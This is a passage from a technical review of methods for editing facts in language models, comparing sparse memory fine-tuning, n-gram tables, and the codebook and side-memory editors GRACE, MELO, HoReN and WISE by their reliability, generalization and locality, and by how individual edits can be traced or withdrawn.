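Four researchers at the University of Michigan repeated the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an openly available model with about half a billion weights, in two papers of 2026. The first is by Goyal and colleagues. The second is by Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. Both compare TF-IDF with a rule based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The rule scores a slot by its contribution to that measure:

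score(i) = p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i))

Here p(i) is the slot's share of all reads in the batch, and q(i) is its share in the background. Gupta and colleagues computed q(i) from the number of individual reads, while Goyal and colleagues computed it from the number of batches in which the slot appeared, as in TF-IDF.

When KL is computed from individual reads, it can rank slots in the opposite order from TF-IDF. Suppose slot A appears in 990 of the 1,000 background batches but accounts for only one in 10,000 background reads, because each batch reads it just a few times. If it receives 4% of the new batch's reads, its KL score is 0.04 × ln(400) = 0.24. Slot B accounts for one background read in a million and 1% of the new batch's reads, so its KL score is 0.01 × ln(10,000) = 0.09. KL therefore ranks A first, although TF-IDF ranks B far ahead. KL can select a slot for training that many texts use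 lightly, which TF-IDF would leave unchanged.

Neither rule was better in every case. Goyal and colleagues found that TF-IDF kept more of the NaturalQuestions score when the new material came from TriviaQA, whereas KL gave steadier results with SimpleQA. Their paper is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size, because they reported curves without a table of scores and described the set-up inconsistently in places. For example, they give the number of samples in the recovery stage as both 20,000 and 10,000.

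### Adding a memory to a finished model

Both Michigan papers also add memory layers to a model built without them. Goyal and colleagues replaced three of Qwen's feed-forward layers, then trained the new memory on general instruction data until the model recovered. Gupta and colleagues compared this with keeping the old layer and adding the output of a memory layer beside it, scaled by a factor α that starts at 0.01.

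Gupta and colleagues placed memory layers of 16,384 slots each at layers 6, 12 and 18. They first trained all the memory weights on 50,000 replies from OpenAssistant, a public set of assistant conversations. They then made three passes over 60,000 four-choice medical exam questions from MedMCQA, changing only the 512 highest-scoring slots in each layer at each step. They measured forgetting by perplexity on WikiText (Wikipedia articles), where lower is better, and by accuracy on TriviaQA.

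| Method | MedMCQA (%) | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 34.4 | 13.15 | 25.6 |
| Memory replaces old layer, KL | 35.4 | 16.58 | 17.9 |
| Memory replaces old layer, TF-IDF | 35.5 | 16.50 | 20.7 |
| Memory beside old layer, KL | 36.9 | 12.72 | 25.2 |
| Memory beside old layer, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.77 | 25.5 |
| Beside, with trained α, KL | 37.8 | 13.14 | 22.3 |
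| Beside, with trained α, TF-IDF | 36.9 | 13.46 | 24.5 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.47 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.91 | 16.3 |

Replacing the old layers worked poorly, raising the exam score by only about one point and causing clear losses elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues credit Lin and colleagues with the same conclusion, but Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with the memory layer in place and never overwrote a trained layer.

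Keeping the old layers worked much better. With KL scoring, the model gained 2.5 points on the exam and lost almost nothing on the other two tests. LoRA gained 4.6 points and full fine-tuning gained 5.4, but both forgot noticeably more. With TF-IDF and a fixed α, the model forgot almost nothing but learned very little.

This is weaker evidence than the original experiment. Lin and colleagues compared methods that had learned about the same amount, while here the methods that forgot less had also learned less. Gupta and colleagues did not report a LoRA run stopped at a gain of 2.5 points, which might also have forgotten less. They also did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the earlier stage on assistant replies. That earlier stage probably explains why perplexity on WikiText fell below the original model's. Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so a gain of 2.5 points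 means 25 more correct answers.

In the variant that also trains α, an update affects every text, including texts that read none of the changed slots, because α multiplies the memory's output for every token. This adds only three trained numbers, one per layer, but an operator can no longer guarantee that any text is unaffected.

The long training run also undid much of the sparsity. Each step selects 512 of 16,384 slots, or 3% of a layer, against 0.05% in the single-fact test by Lin and colleagues. With 16 examples per batch, three passes over 60,000 examples take 11,250 steps, enough to select each slot about 350 times on average. Each step changes few slots, but the whole run may well change most of the table. The original test on passages has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its 1,824 steps of 10,000 slots select each slot about 18 times on average.

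Both groups worked with small models and measured mostly factual recall. Jessy Lin expects memory layers to do better in larger models, because small models have to pack many meanings into the same weights, but had no large-scale test to support this. Lin also acknowledges in the blog post that a searchable datastore is a more natural choice for only adding facts.

### Training tables whose addresses come from the words

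The largest test of training only a memory table used a model with computed addresses. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion weights and a separate n-gram table of 320 million rows. The model learned seven tasks in sequence, each requiring it to produce inflected word forms in one language, such as Navajo or Albanian. For each task, Wu trained every row that the model reads when processing the training text, without ranking them. Training on all seven tasks changed 0.21% of the table.

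Wu measured how far the model's final hidden states moved on unrelated mathematics and code problems. Training the table moved them by 26% and 15%, nearly all of it during the first task. A single LoRA adapter trained on all seven tasks moved them by 97% and 39%. But the table learned less. Right after the Navajo task, the model got 6 of 64 test words right with the table and 23 with LoRA. After all seven tasks, overall accuracy was 57% for the table and 66% for LoRA. Training on later tasks also damaged what the table had learned from earlier ones, because the tasks' texts share rows.

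The 26% movement on mathematics problems is surprising for an update that changed so little of the table. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) offers a likely explanation. It updates the same table by a different method, using a small trained network to compute the new values without a gradient step. Wu traced most of the resulting disturbance to eight rows for pairs of formatting tokens. Every training example wrote to these rows, and the changes grew to 4 to 12 times the size of the original values. Setting the changes in those eight rows to zero removed more than 98% of the disturbance on mathematics problems at the layer where the model reads the table.

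The background factor in TF-IDF is meant to exclude these high-traffic slots, but it would do so only if the background text contains the same formatting. A chatbot marks the start and end of each turn with special tokens that plain web pages do not contain. If the background is web text, a slot that the model reads at those tokens would look rare and specific and get a high score in every batch.

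In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a graded penalty in place of a cut-off. Their method writes facts into the n-gram table of LongCat-Flash-Lite. It first finds, for each fact, the change in the table's output that would make the model give the new answer across several phrasings. It then solves for the changes to individual rows, u_j, that come closest to producing those outputs while keeping this penalty small:

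Σ λ_j ‖u_j‖²

The weight λ_j is larger for rows that belong to short or frequent phrases, so the solution puts more of the change in rows that the model reads for few other texts.

Cai and colleagues compared this with two forms of plain memory fine-tuning after 2,000 successive edits from CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts. The first two scores in the table below correspond to reliability and generalization. The third differs slightly from locality because it is the share of unrelated questions for which the model still prefers the correct answer.

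| Method | Edited question | Rewordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Train rows read at every token | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
| Train rows read at the end of the subject's name | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Training only the rows that the model reads at the last token of the subject's name gave nearly all of the protection for unrelated questions, which fits the observation by Lin and colleagues that the selected slots cluster around names. Removing the penalty lowered the average of the three scores only from 93.9 to 93.4. EngramEdit gained the most on rewordings, mainly because it solves for all phrasings and edits together. When Cai and colleagues solved for each phrasing separately, the score on rewordings fell from 97.0 to 72.8. The generated phrasings also helped, since they bring in more of the rows that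 the model might read for a new wording.

### Repeated passes and sudden overfitting

*Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a failure that matters for any plan to train memory tables on a small amount of text. When a model with n-gram tables trains on the same text a second time, its error on that text keeps falling while its error on new text stops improving or rises. The gap between the two errors jumps at the start of each new pass. This happened in a small transformer and in a DeepSeek-style model with Engram tables. Without the tables, the gap stayed small.

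Their explanation is that if the training text contains a phrase only twice, the model has seen at most two of the words that can follow it, and each further pass makes those words more likely and all the others less so. In an ordinary network, training on related phrases partly corrects this, but the correction is weaker in a table because each phrase has its own rows. To test this, Yu and colleagues excluded a random 2% of three-word contexts from the training objective after the first pass. During the second pass, the gap for those contexts grew by 0.007, compared with 1.018 when they were included.

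Fine-tuning on small datasets produces the same conditions. Yu and colleagues took a model with a gap of 0.21 and trained it for five passes over small sets of ordinary text, code or mathematics. The gap rose to 2.46 for text, 0.92 for code and 0.68 for mathematics. When they froze the table and trained only the rest of the model, the gap was 0.34 for text, 0.20 for code and 0.16 for mathematics.

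The finding applies directly to tables such as Engram. Whether it also applies to learned keys is uncertain, because Yu and colleagues did not test them. They trace the effect to the fixed link between a phrase and its rows, whereas similar phrases can share slots when the keys are learned. But selecting slots by TF-IDF score favors those that few other texts read, which makes a learned memory more like the isolated rows in which the problem is worst.

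For a single fact, part of this sharpening is intended, since the operator wants the model to say "Friedrich Merz" after "The chancellor of Germany is". It does harm when the model reads the same slots for other sentences that should continue differently. Lin and colleagues largely avoided repetition by training on each fact for one step, with 64 different paraphrases. Gupta and colleagues made three passes over the same questions, so their set-up is more exposed to this harm. An operator who repeats the data can check for it by keeping some sentences about the same subjects out of training and comparing the error on them just before and just after each new pass begins.

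## Storing single corrections in a codebook beside the model

Sparse memory fine-tuning works only on a model that has a memory table, and Lin and colleagues trained at least 25 slots to teach such a model one fact. An operator can instead attach a codebook to any already trained transformer and store a correction as a single entry. Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced the best-known codebook editor, GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing), in 2022 and presented it at NeurIPS in 2023. GRACE adds a codebook to one layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

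### One edit, step by step

Suppose a deployed model still completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with Olaf Scholz. GRACE corrects it in four steps:

1. It runs the sentence through the model and saves the hidden state that enters the chosen layer. This saved state is the key.
2. It creates a value, a vector as long as the layer's output, and uses it in place of that output.
3. It trains the value, and nothing else, for up to 100 gradient steps so that the model answers "Friedrich Merz".
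4. It stores the key, the value, the new answer and a deferral radius, which begins at a fixed setting called the starting radius.

When the model later processes text, GRACE measures the distance from the state entering the layer to every key and picks the nearest. If the distance to that key is smaller than the key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer computes its output from its original weights. In models that generate text, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

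A memory layer mixes the values of a hundred or more slots for each token, whereas a GRACE layer uses at most one entry. An operator who logs the index of the matching entry therefore knows which entry could have affected an answer. When no entry matches, the answer is the same as before editing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) confirmed this on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, where the edited and unedited models' scores on Wikipedia text agreed to sixteen digits.

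### Adding, expanding and splitting entries

In Hartvigsen and colleagues' pseudocode, GRACE measures the distance from the next edit to the nearest existing key and compares it with the sum of that key's radius and the starting radius. If the distance is larger, the edit gets its own entry. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the edit has the same answer as the existing key.

Take a codebook with one entry, key A, whose radius is 3, and let the starting radius also be 3.

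| New edit | Distance from A | Operation | A's radius afterwards | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 8 | Add | 3 | Radius 3 |
| Same answer as A | 4 | Expand | 6 | None |
| Different answer | 4 | Split | 2 | Radius 2 |

If an existing codebook entry and a new edit each have a radius of 3, their regions overlap when their centers are 4 apart but not when they are 8 apart. When the regions overlap and the answers agree, GRACE adds the starting radius to the existing entry's radius, and the new edit shares that entry's value. If the answers differ, GRACE creates a second entry and gives both a radius of half the distance between them.

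A split can undo part of an earlier edit. A rewording of A's question at distance 2.5 used to get the corrected answer but now lies outside A's radius of 2, so the model returns to its old answer. The record of the new edit therefore has to include A's previous radius, because deleting the new entry would not restore it. Expansion, by contrast, can apply an edit too widely. If A's radius grows to 6 on the evidence of a single input at distance 4, it grows in every direction, and an unrelated question at distance 5 on the far side of A would now get A's answer.

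The main text of the paper describes the overlap test differently from the pseudocode. In the text, an edit gets its own entry whenever it lies outside every existing radius, so a distance of 4 would be enough, since A's radius is 3. The next paragraph, like the pseudocode, calls for an expansion or a split if the regions would overlap. The text also enlarges A's radius only far enough to include the new input, to just over 4, while the pseudocode enlarges it to 6. Anyone who rebuilds GRACE from the paper has to choose between these rules, and the larger radius will capture more unrelated questions.

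Neither version correctly handles a fact that changes twice. If Germany gets another chancellor and the operator corrects the same sentence again, the new key is identical to the old one, so the distance between them is zero. Because the answers differ, the split gives both entries a radius of zero. An entry applies only when the distance is smaller than its radius, so neither applies, and the model returns to its original answer, Olaf Scholz. Overwriting the old value would avoid this, but the published rules do not include that step.

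### What the first experiments measured

Hartvigsen and colleagues fed three small models a separate stream of corrections each. The first model answered questions from zsRE, a set of factual questions with rewordings, and was scored by F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the words of an answer overlap with the correct ones. The second sorted US Supreme Court documents by topic, under labelling rules that had changed over time, and was scored by accuracy. The third was given sentences from Wikipedia to replace the matching false sentences in machine-written biographies, and was scored by perplexity, where lower is better.

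| Task and model | Edits | Keys | Original test data, before and after | Edited items, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, T5 (60 million weights) | 1,000 | 137 | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.31, 0.96 |
| Court documents, BERT (110 million) | 381 | 252 | 0.99, 0.81 | 0.55, 0.82 |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | 1,392 | 1,341 | 15.98, 15.84 | 132.7, 7.14 |

Other methods did well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. On zsRE, fine-tuning on each error in turn scored 0.56 on the original test data and 0.82 on the edits. Periodic retraining on all past edits scored 0.99 on the edits but only 0.27 on the original data. On the court documents, GRACE's score on older cases fell by 18 points although no weight had changed, because frozen weights protect only inputs outside every radius.

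The codebook stored 1,000 edits under 137 keys. The edits were 200 questions in five wordings each, and the codebook grouped rewordings together. One key, for example, served five versions of a question about the war in which Carlos W. Colby fought. In the biographies, every corrected sentence was different, and the codebook needed a new key for almost every edit. Grouping saves space, but one entry then stands for about seven edits, and an operator cannot withdraw one of them alone.

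Each codebook entry for a small T5 model holds 1,537 numbers (1,024 for the key, 512 for the value and one for the radius), so 137 entries add about 0.35% to the model's size.

Searching the codebook takes time at every use. The edited T5 model ran 1.32 times slower than the original, and the delay stayed the same as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries, because the hardware compares a query with all the keys in one operation. The slowdown can be greater on larger models. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) measured 100 milliseconds per query for GRACE on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 30 for AlphaEdit, which writes its edits into the existing weights and so adds no computation. On a model with 32 billion weights, the times were 330 and 90 milliseconds.

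### Choosing the layer and the starting radius

The operator has to decide which layer gets the codebook. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 edits to T5 at different depths and tested each version on held-out rewordings. Blocks 2 and 4 of the model's eight encoder blocks did well, while blocks 0 and 6 needed more keys and generalized worse. They argue that a layer is easier to edit if it places questions with the same meaning close together. In GPT2-XL they used the thirty-sixth layer, because edits at later layers succeeded less consistently. They give the layer for their main T5 result as block 4 in one appendix and block 7 in another. In a separate test, block 7 was much harder to edit.

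The starting radius sets how far a new edit reaches. With a small radius of 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 entries over 1,000 inputs, and 60% of the unseen rewordings eventually fell inside some entry's radius. Larger radii gave smaller codebooks and better generalization, but the model lost more of its original answers.

A radius that works well for one model is a poor guide to the right radius for another, because hidden states differ in size across layers and models. Hartvigsen and colleagues used 0.5 for a small T5 model on zsRE. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a related editor, used 75 for the same model, 10 for a larger T5 and 1 for GPT2-XL.

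### Rewordings outside every radius

GRACE's main weakness appeared when other researchers applied it to larger models. Wang and colleagues used it on LLaMA-2-7B with zsRE questions and tested one rewording of each.

| Edits so far | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

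After 1,000 edits the model still answered most of the edited questions correctly, but it failed on nearly all the rewordings. On Mistral-7B generalization fell to 0.02. The unedited model scored 0.36 on these questions, and a codebook that matched nothing would leave its answers unchanged. If the scores are comparable, some rewordings must have matched the wrong entry.

Wang and colleagues attribute this problem to GRACE's key, which comes from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. In T5's encoder, the state of every token draws on the whole sentence. LLaMA and most current models read only from left to right and use the last token's state to predict the next word, so that state reflects how the sentence ends as well as what it is about. The key for "Who leads Germany?" may therefore lie closer to the key for "Who leads France?" than to the key for "Name the head of the German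 government."

*In-Cell Learning* reports both effects in its Qwen3 model. When all 507 test prompts were stored as edits, the model recalled 91.1% of the facts overall but 0% in two subject areas and 18% in a third. Prompts built from the same template had keys so close together that later edits displaced earlier ones. When only 108 prompts were edited and all 507 were tested, recall was 2.0%, the same as for the unedited model. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which introduces an editor for facts that change over time, also reports that GRACE did reasonably well on direct questions but clearly worse on reworded ones.

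A larger starting radius does not help, because each split sets the two radii to half the distance between the keys, whatever the starting radius was. If questions with different answers lie close together, splits happen constantly and the radii shrink. A rewording can then get the edited answer only if it lies closer to its own key than half the distance from that key to a conflicting one. Wang and colleagues tried starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, and generalization stayed low with all of them.

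### MELO: clusters that switch on trained blocks

Later codebook editors changed what the model compares, what an entry contributes, or both.

| Editor | What it compares | When an entry applies | What the entry contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | State of the last prompt token, by distance | Inside the nearest key's radius | A vector that replaces the layer's output |
| MELO | State of the last token, by distance | Inside the nearest cluster's radius | A small LoRA block in later layers |
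| HoReN | Average state of the last 60% of tokens, by angle | Similarity above one threshold for the whole model | A vector added to the layer's output |

MELO groups the keys of edits that share an answer into clusters, each with a centre and a radius. The value stored with each key is the number of a LoRA block, a small set of added weights. Each batch of edits trains its own block, so later batches do not overwrite earlier ones. For a new input, MELO finds the nearest cluster. If the input lies inside that cluster's radius, MELO switches on the block of the closest key in the cluster. Otherwise, the model runs on its original weights.

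Yu and colleagues store corrections in LoRA blocks, whereas GRACE uses single vectors. The main gain is speed. On the small T5 model, their method made 2,464 edits a minute in batches of 100, while GRACE, which handles edits one at a time, made 48. It also added fewer parameters for 1,000 edits (0.12 million against 0.51 million). A LoRA block can also learn more than a single vector. On the GPT2-XL biographies, their method reduced perplexity on the corrected sentences to 1.04, compared with 7.14 for GRACE, but its perplexity on ordinary web text was slightly worse (17.45 against 15.84).

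MELO does little to help with rewordings in left-to-right models, since it too matches on the state of the last token. On T5, it scored 0.97 on unseen rewordings, but GRACE already scored 0.94 there. Yu and colleagues did not run that test on GPT2-XL.

MELO can also delete earlier edits from its database. When a new edit conflicts with a nearby cluster, MELO shrinks that cluster and removes any edits that now fall outside it. Yu and colleagues found that larger starting cluster radii caused more of these conflicts and more forgotten edits. An operator can delete the key of a single edit but cannot separate out its effect on the weights, because the whole batch shares one block.

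### HoReN: matching by direction

Fang and colleagues argue that GRACE stores edits well enough but fails to retrieve them. In their tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B, GRACE still had a reliability of 0.99 after 10,000 edits, but its generalization was 0.06. HoReN keeps the codebook and changes how inputs are matched to its entries.

It builds the key from the average state of the last 60% of the prompt's tokens. It then scales every key and query to length 1 and compares them by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An entry applies if its cosine with the query exceeds a shared threshold, which is 0.85 for LLaMA-3.1 and 0.55 for Qwen2.5. Because entries don't have their own radii, a new edit cannot shrink the range of queries that an old one applies to.

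Before the comparison, HoReN moves the query slightly towards the keys it most resembles. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, which recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy of it. With q for the query and K for the table of keys, the step is

p = softmax(20 · qKᵀ)

q_new = pK, scaled to length 1

q ← 0.9q + 0.1q_new, scaled to length 1

Suppose the codebook has two keys at right angles and the query for a reworded question lies 33 degrees from the first. Its cosine with that key is 0.84, just under the threshold of 0.85. The softmax puts more than 99% of the weight on the first key, and the step turns the query to about 30 degrees from it. This raises the cosine to 0.87, so the entry applies. An unrelated question resembles all the keys about equally, so the softmax spreads its weight and the step does not pull its query towards any one key.

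Repeating the step eventually makes every query drift onto stored keys, whether or not it concerns an edit. Locality fell to about 0.6 after four steps and to about 0.07 after eight. HoReN therefore takes one step and stores each new key as it was before the step, so that keys do not gradually collect around earlier ones.

Fang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, after 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B.

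| Matching rule | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE's distance rule | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Vectors scaled to length 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Scaled vectors and one Hopfield step | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

All three versions averaged the last 60% of the tokens, and GRACE's rule did no better with this average than with the last token alone. The final token is therefore only part of the problem, because vector length, which varies with the form of the prompt, also distorts the comparison. Even with vectors of equal length, the choice of tokens matters. When HoReN averaged 30% of the tokens or fewer, generalization was between 0.47 and 0.67. When it averaged 80% or more, locality dropped to between 0.74 and 0.84, because prompts with similar openings began to match each other.

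When a single key dominates, as in the example, the step has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.82. Fang and colleagues held the threshold fixed for the comparison in the last row of the table, so it is unclear how much of the gain a slightly lower threshold would have produced without the step.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* that editors which keep edits outside the weights struggle with large numbers of them. HoReN is a counterexample on zsRE, where all three of its scores were still about 0.89 or higher after 50,000 edits. It did less well on other material. On GPT-OSS-20B, where Fang and colleagues had to attach the codebook to an attention layer, its generalization score was between 0.66 and 0.69.

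The results on WikiBigEdit, a benchmark built from Wikidata, are more worrying for an operator. Its locality questions are about the same subjects as the edits, such as a question about Germany's president after an edit about its chancellor. After 1,000 edits, HoReN's locality there was 0.65, so about a third of the tokens in those answers had changed. A similarity threshold cannot easily separate a rewording of an edited question from a different question about the same subject.

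HoReN also has no rule for a fact that changes twice. If a new edit matches an existing key but has a different answer, HoReN adds an entry and keeps the old one. When the operator corrects the same sentence again, the two keys are identical, their scores tie, and the matching rule does not favor the newer answer. Fang and colleagues list conflicts between edits over time as future work.

HoReN's codebook grows with every edit. On LLaMA-3.1-8B it adds about 4 million trained parameters per 1,000 edits, and counting the keys would roughly double that. WISE, the editor by Wang and colleagues, instead writes all its edits into a fixed-size side memory, which has about 59 million parameters in the same model. By Fang and colleagues' count, which leaves out the keys, the codebook becomes larger than the side memory after 14,000 to 15,000 edits.

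## Storing many edits in a second copy of one layer

WISE (Wang et al., 2024) trains all its edits into a side memory, which is a copy of part of one layer. Wang and colleagues designed it this way because codebook editors such as GRACE, which give each edit its own entry, rarely recognize a reworded question. Trained weights can learn a fact across many wordings, but many edits then share the same weights.

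### Two matrices and a routing score

In a feed-forward layer, the keys turn the hidden state into activations, which the layer then multiplies by a matrix of values, W. WISE starts by copying W into a side memory, W′, which initially gives the same output as the original. Training then changes only W′. In LLaMA-2-7B the matrix has 11,008 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 45 million weights, so the copy adds 0.64% to the model's size.

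For each input x, WISE computes a routing score:

Δ(x) = ‖a(x)·(W′ − W)‖

The double bars mean the length of the vector. The layer uses W′ if the score is above a threshold ε, and W otherwise.

The score is the size of the change that the copy would make to the layer's output. Suppose a layer has two rows of values, and training has changed the first row of the copy by (3, 4) and left the second row alone. For an input with activations (5, 0), the copy would change the output by 5 × (3, 4) = (15, 20), which has length 25. For an input with activations (0.5, 6), the change would be (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5. If the threshold is 20, only the first input uses the copy.

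An input that scores below the threshold gets exactly the output it had before editing, whatever the copy contains. However, WISE never compares an input with the edits themselves. An unrelated input gets a high score if the edits happen to disturb it strongly, so WISE uses the copy on the unrelated inputs that the copy damages most.

WISE uses one threshold for all edits, equal to the lowest score that any edit produced when it was trained. A new edit can lower the threshold but cannot raise it. If one poorly trained edit scores 8 while the others score above 20, the threshold becomes 8 for every input. An operator who later withdraws that edit needs a record of the other scores to raise the threshold again.

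### The margin loss

Because the score depends on how much the copy changes the output, training has to make that change large for edits and small for everything else. WISE does this with a margin loss, which it adds to the usual loss for giving the new answer. With x_e for an edit and x_i for an unrelated text, the margin loss is

max(0, Δ(x_i) − 5) + max(0, 20 − Δ(x_e)) + max(0, 10 − (Δ(x_e) − Δ(x_i)))

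An unrelated text adds to the loss if it scores above 5, and an edit adds to it if it scores below 20. The last term adds to the loss unless the edit scores at least 10 higher than the unrelated text. Scores that meet the first two targets are already at least 15 apart, so the last term can matter only when a score misses its target.

The margin loss protects unrelated answers but makes the edits somewhat less effective. When Wang and colleagues left it out, locality after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B fell from 1.00 to 0.72, while reliability rose from 0.77 to 0.84 and generalization rose from 0.72 to 0.79.

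The choice of layer also affects whether the scores separate. In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, a side memory at layer 26 gave about 80% reliability and generalization with full locality. Editing failed at the earliest layers and the last one, where locality fell as low as 9.6%. The main tests used layer 27.

They also trained each edit with ten short random prefixes, generated by the model itself, in front of the question. Without these prefixes, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.15 lower and generalization was 0.17 lower.

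### Random masks and merging

A thousand edits in one matrix can overwrite each other, as they do in ordinary fine-tuning. WISE therefore divides the edits into groups called shards, usually two. Each shard has its own copy of the side memory and a random mask, a fixed pattern that limits training to 20% of the weights.

Because the masks are random, they overlap. Each weight has a 0.2 chance of being in each mask, so the two shards share 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the matrix's weights, which is a fifth of each shard. In LLaMA-2-7B, each shard has about 9 million weights, of which 1.8 million are also in the other. Together the shards cover 36% of the matrix.

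When the shards are full, WISE merges them into one matrix with a technique called TIES. For each shard, TIES subtracts the original weights to find the changes and drops the smallest ones. It then decides each weight separately:

| Change in shard 1 | Change in shard 2 | Merged change |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | none | +0.6 |
| +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

TIES averages the shards' changes if they agree in direction. If they disagree, it keeps the direction with the larger total. In a test that merged two shards of 50 edits each, reliability was 0.85 with TIES and 0.63 with plain averaging. But an operator cannot tell from a merged change of +0.4 what each shard contributed.

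Masks that do not overlap would avoid this. Each changed weight would belong to only one shard, so an operator could remove a shard from the merged matrix by restoring its original weights. Wang and colleagues tested such masks to see whether overlap helps or harms merging, and found that it helps. With two shards of 30% each, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.76 without overlap and 0.79 with it. With five shards of 20% each, it was 0.64 without overlap and 0.73 with it. They suggest that the shared weights act as anchors that keep the merged shards compatible. Keeping shards separable would therefore lower reliability slightly with two shards and considerably more with five.

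### Results after 1,000 and 3,000 edits

The main test used questions from zsRE on LLaMA-2-7B, with unrelated questions from NaturalQuestions.

| Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

GRACE had higher reliability on the same test but failed on nearly all the rewordings. A fine-tuning method that penalizes changes to important weights did almost as well as WISE on the edits, with a reliability of 0.76 and a score of 0.69 on rewordings, but its locality was 0.08. On this evidence, the copy stores edits about as well as that method does, and the routing provides the locality.

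WISE also handled long corrections better than GRACE. After 600 edits that replaced false sentences with ones from Wikipedia, perplexity on the corrected sentences was 3.12 for WISE and 9.34 for GRACE, though WISE did much worse on free text that it had not trained on.

Many of the failures were partly right. When asked who designed Lahti Town Hall, the edited model answered "Wime Kaurismäki" instead of the edit's target, "Aki Kaurismäki". When a codebook misses a question, the model gives its old answer, whereas a side memory can produce an answer that is neither the old one nor the new one.

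To go beyond 1,000 edits, Wang and colleagues compared two versions. WISE-Merge keeps merging new shards into a single side memory. WISE-Retrieve starts another side memory when one is full. For each input, it uses the side memory with the highest routing score, if that score is above the threshold. They also ran WISE-Retrieve with perfect routing, in which the test program always chose the side memory that held the edit. Locality was 1.00 throughout.

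| Version | Reliability, 2,000 edits | Generalization, 2,000 edits | Reliability, 3,000 edits | Generalization, 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE-Merge | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| WISE-Retrieve | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| WISE-Retrieve, perfect routing | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

At 3,000 edits, WISE-Retrieve chose the right side memory only about 60% of the time. If the questions it routed correctly scored 0.75, the average with perfect routing, the other 40% must have scored about 0.40 to give the overall average of 0.61. The unedited model scored 0.36, so by this estimate an edit helps little when the method retrieves the wrong side memory.

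Wang and colleagues think the routing errors arise because the zsRE questions are all similar, so several side memories give the same question a high score. They reduced the errors by replaying earlier edits while training each new side memory and penalizing it for responding to them. This raised correct routing to nearly 88%, but replay requires the operator to keep the text of the old edits.

WISE has done less well on newer models. Fang and colleagues tested it on four, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and found reliability between 0.55 and 0.70 after 1,000 edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, locality was only 0.60. In their test of up to 50,000 edits on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the geometric mean of the three scores gradually fell to 0.51. They attribute the failures of WISE and GRACE mainly to routing. The 3,000-edit test supports this only in part, because a quarter of the edits still failed with perfect routing.

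### What an operator can list and remove

With WISE-Merge, an operator can subtract the original matrix from the side memory to list every weight that changed. With two shards, that list has up to 16 million entries, and the operator cannot match them to individual edits, even with a separate record of the edits' texts. A log can record whether the model used the side memory for an answer, but this shows only whether some edit was responsible, not which one.

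Wang and colleagues point out that users can discard the side memory if the edits are unnecessary or harmful. This restores the original model exactly but removes all the edits. To withdraw one edit out of 1,000, a user would have to start from a fresh copy and train the other 999 again. The original zsRE run took about four hours.

WISE-Retrieve lets the operator log which side memory the model used for each answer and delete one side memory while keeping the others. At the load used in the 1,000-edit test, the smallest unit the operator can delete still holds 1,000 edits if WISE merges the two shards of each side memory, as the published pseudocode does, or 500 if the shards stay separate. Deleting a side memory may also fail to restore the old answers, because similar questions get high scores from several side memories. A question that used the deleted one may now go to another and get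 an answer intended for a different question.

Keeping the side memories separate adds little delay or memory use. WISE-Merge slows the model by a constant 3% or so, while WISE-Retrieve's delay grew to about 7% after 3,000 edits. Each additional side memory takes up about 0.18 gigabytes.

In the merging test with 100 edits, reliability fell from 0.85 to 0.67 when TIES was combined with a method that deletes a random part of each shard's changes and rescales the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that a shard's changes are indivisible, so there is no known part that an operator could remove to withdraw a single edit.

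*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) instead trains a separate small module for each edit. A router compares the incoming question's state with the stored state of each edit and switches on the closest edit's module if the match is close enough. The modules act only on later layers, so training a new one does not alter the stored states. An operator can therefore list the modules edit by edit, but has to store and search one module per edit.

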